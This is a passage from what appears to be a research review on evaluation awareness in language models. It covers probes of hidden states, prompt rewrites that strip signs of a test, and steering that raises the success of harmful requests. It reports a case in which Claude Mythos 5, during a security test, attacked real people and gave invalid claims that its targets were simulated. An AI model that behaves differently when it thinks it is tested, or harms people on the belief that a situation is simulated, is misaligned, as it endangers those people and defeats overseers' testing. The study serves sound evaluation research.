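So the larger models relied on context more than the smaller ones did, but still relied mainly on format. Because the reason a model gives may not be what produced its classification, Singh and Chaudhary traced the classification back to individual tokens in two Phi-3 models. The most influential 5% of tokens accounted for about 70% of the signal in the smaller model and 45% in the larger. This is consistent with the larger model relying less on a few obvious markers, but it doesn't show that the model understood the context.

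When Singh and Chaudhary had a model edit prompts to remove the signs of a test, 56% of Gemma 3 4B's classifications changed from test to real use, but only 40.5% of Gemma 3 12B's did. If this trend continues, removing the signs will be less effective on much larger models. To hide a test from a model that recognises the test's purpose, a tester would have to change that purpose, and then the prompts would no longer make the same request.

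### A model's answers against its hidden states

Nayan and colleagues also compared a model's answers about prompts with a probe's predictions from the model's hidden states. They asked Gemma-2-9B whether prompts came from a test or from real use, then repeated the question with three kinds of rewrite. They trained the probe only on the hidden states for the original prompts and tested it on others.

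| Version | Model's accuracy | Probe's AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.575 | 0.996 |
| Asks for reasoning in JSON, to be evaluated | 0.510 | 0.983 |
| Says that the AI is undergoing testing | 0.427 | 0.991 |
| Adds that training will modify an AI that doesn't comply | 0.338 | 0.991 |

The model answered the last version very differently from the original, but the probe could still distinguish tests from real use almost perfectly based on the model's internal states. Nayan and colleagues conclude that the rewrites destroyed the model's answer but not its representation of that distinction.

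However, the versions that caused the largest losses tell the model that it is being tested, so they are not rewordings. With the last version, the model's accuracy rose by 5 points on the test prompts and fell by 52.5 points on the real-use prompts, which it now often classified as tests. If a prompt states that it is a test, a model that classifies it as one has arguably understood it. The benchmark counts that answer as wrong because it keeps the label the prompt had before the edit.

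Accuracy and AUC also measure different things. Suppose a model gives "test" a probability of 60% on every test prompt and 40% on every real-use prompt, and an added sentence raises both by 30 points. The model now answers "test" every time, so its accuracy drops from 100% to 50%. Its AUC stays at 1, because the test prompts still score higher than the real-use prompts. Part of the disagreement between Gemma's answers and its hidden states could arise in this way.

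The added text must have done more than make every prompt look like a test, because a uniform shift never takes accuracy below 50% when the test prompts score higher than the real-use prompts. At 33.8% accuracy, the model must have labelled real-use prompts as tests about 32 percentage points more often than it did actual test prompts.

The probe may also have succeeded by picking up details of this dataset rather than a general representation of being tested. The same text was added to every prompt, so the original differences between the two groups, such as topic or phrasing, remained. A second probe, which used only the difference between the groups' average hidden states, stayed near chance, which is also consistent with this explanation.

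Neutral paraphrases, which added no such announcement, are better evidence that ordinary rewording matters. They significantly lowered the accuracy of 13 of 36 models, and the average change was about −5 points, although they also helped some models.

Nayan and colleagues tested whether the internal signal affects behaviour in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by pushing the model's hidden states, at three layers, along the direction that separates tests from real use. Pushing towards "test" raised the success rate of harmful requests by 7.5 points, while a push of the same size in a random direction lowered it by 2.5. So something along that direction affects behaviour, at least in this model. The result resembles that of Xiong and colleagues, in that behaviour got worse as the situation became more test-like.

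Across models, though, different measures of evaluation awareness hardly agreed. There was a correlation of only −0.11 between how well a model's answers distinguished tests from real use and how well a probe did. A tester trying to show that two prompts look equally realistic to a model would therefore get different results from different measures.

### Same request, different situation

Suppose a model behaves differently when a prompt is changed to look less like a test. The difference in behaviour is a fault if prompts count as equivalent whenever they contain the same request. If equivalent prompts must also suggest the same situation, these two are not equivalent.

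Anthropic's published constitution for Claude, a statement of how the model should act, supports the stricter view. The conduct it describes includes "Behaving consistently, whether or not you think you're being tested or observed". cheema calls this property evaluation invariance. If a model has it, test results apply to real use even when the model recognises the test.

A model's belief that it is in a test is a poor excuse for harmful behaviour. In July 2026, during a security test at the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in replications that the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly,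 that attacking would harm real people. They recommend that testers treat such conduct as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

The opposing argument is that wording is evidence about what the asker wants. A request to play a villain and a request for help with a crime can describe the same events, and a good assistant should respond to them differently. A model that treated every story as possibly real would be useless for writing fiction. If rewriting a prompt turns one kind of request into the other, the tester should want the response to change.

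Both arguments can be right, because they concern different cases. What matters is whether the best response depends on the situation being real, given how unsure the model should be. As an invented example, suppose that completing a task by an attack is worth 10 points, and that harming real people costs 1,000. If $p$ is the probability that the people are real, the attack is worthwhile only when

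$$1000\,p < 10, \quad \text{so } p < 1\%$$

A model should hold back from harming people whether it is sure they are real or 95% sure it is in a simulation. A test-like version and a realistic version of such a prompt therefore call for the same conduct, and it is a fault if the model behaves differently between them. The best response does change between a clearly fictional role-play, where a lie harms nobody, and a prompt where the same words would be advice to a real employee.

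This test of equivalence requires a moral judgement about which conduct is best, or at least which differences would be acceptable. Even when a behavioural test has no single correct answer, its author must make this judgement to compare two versions. Writing it down before running the models at least stops the results from influencing it. For example, a tester could require that a model refuse the attack in both versions, while allowing its tone and the length of its explanation to vary.

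The tester should also change one thing at a time. For the prompt about Emily, that means writing a more natural version in which the model still speaks as the employee, and a test-like version in which someone asks for advice. If deception falls only when the task changes from acting to advising, the models are responding to what they are asked to do. If it also falls when the role-play looks more natural, the prompt's apparent realism is affecting their behaviour.
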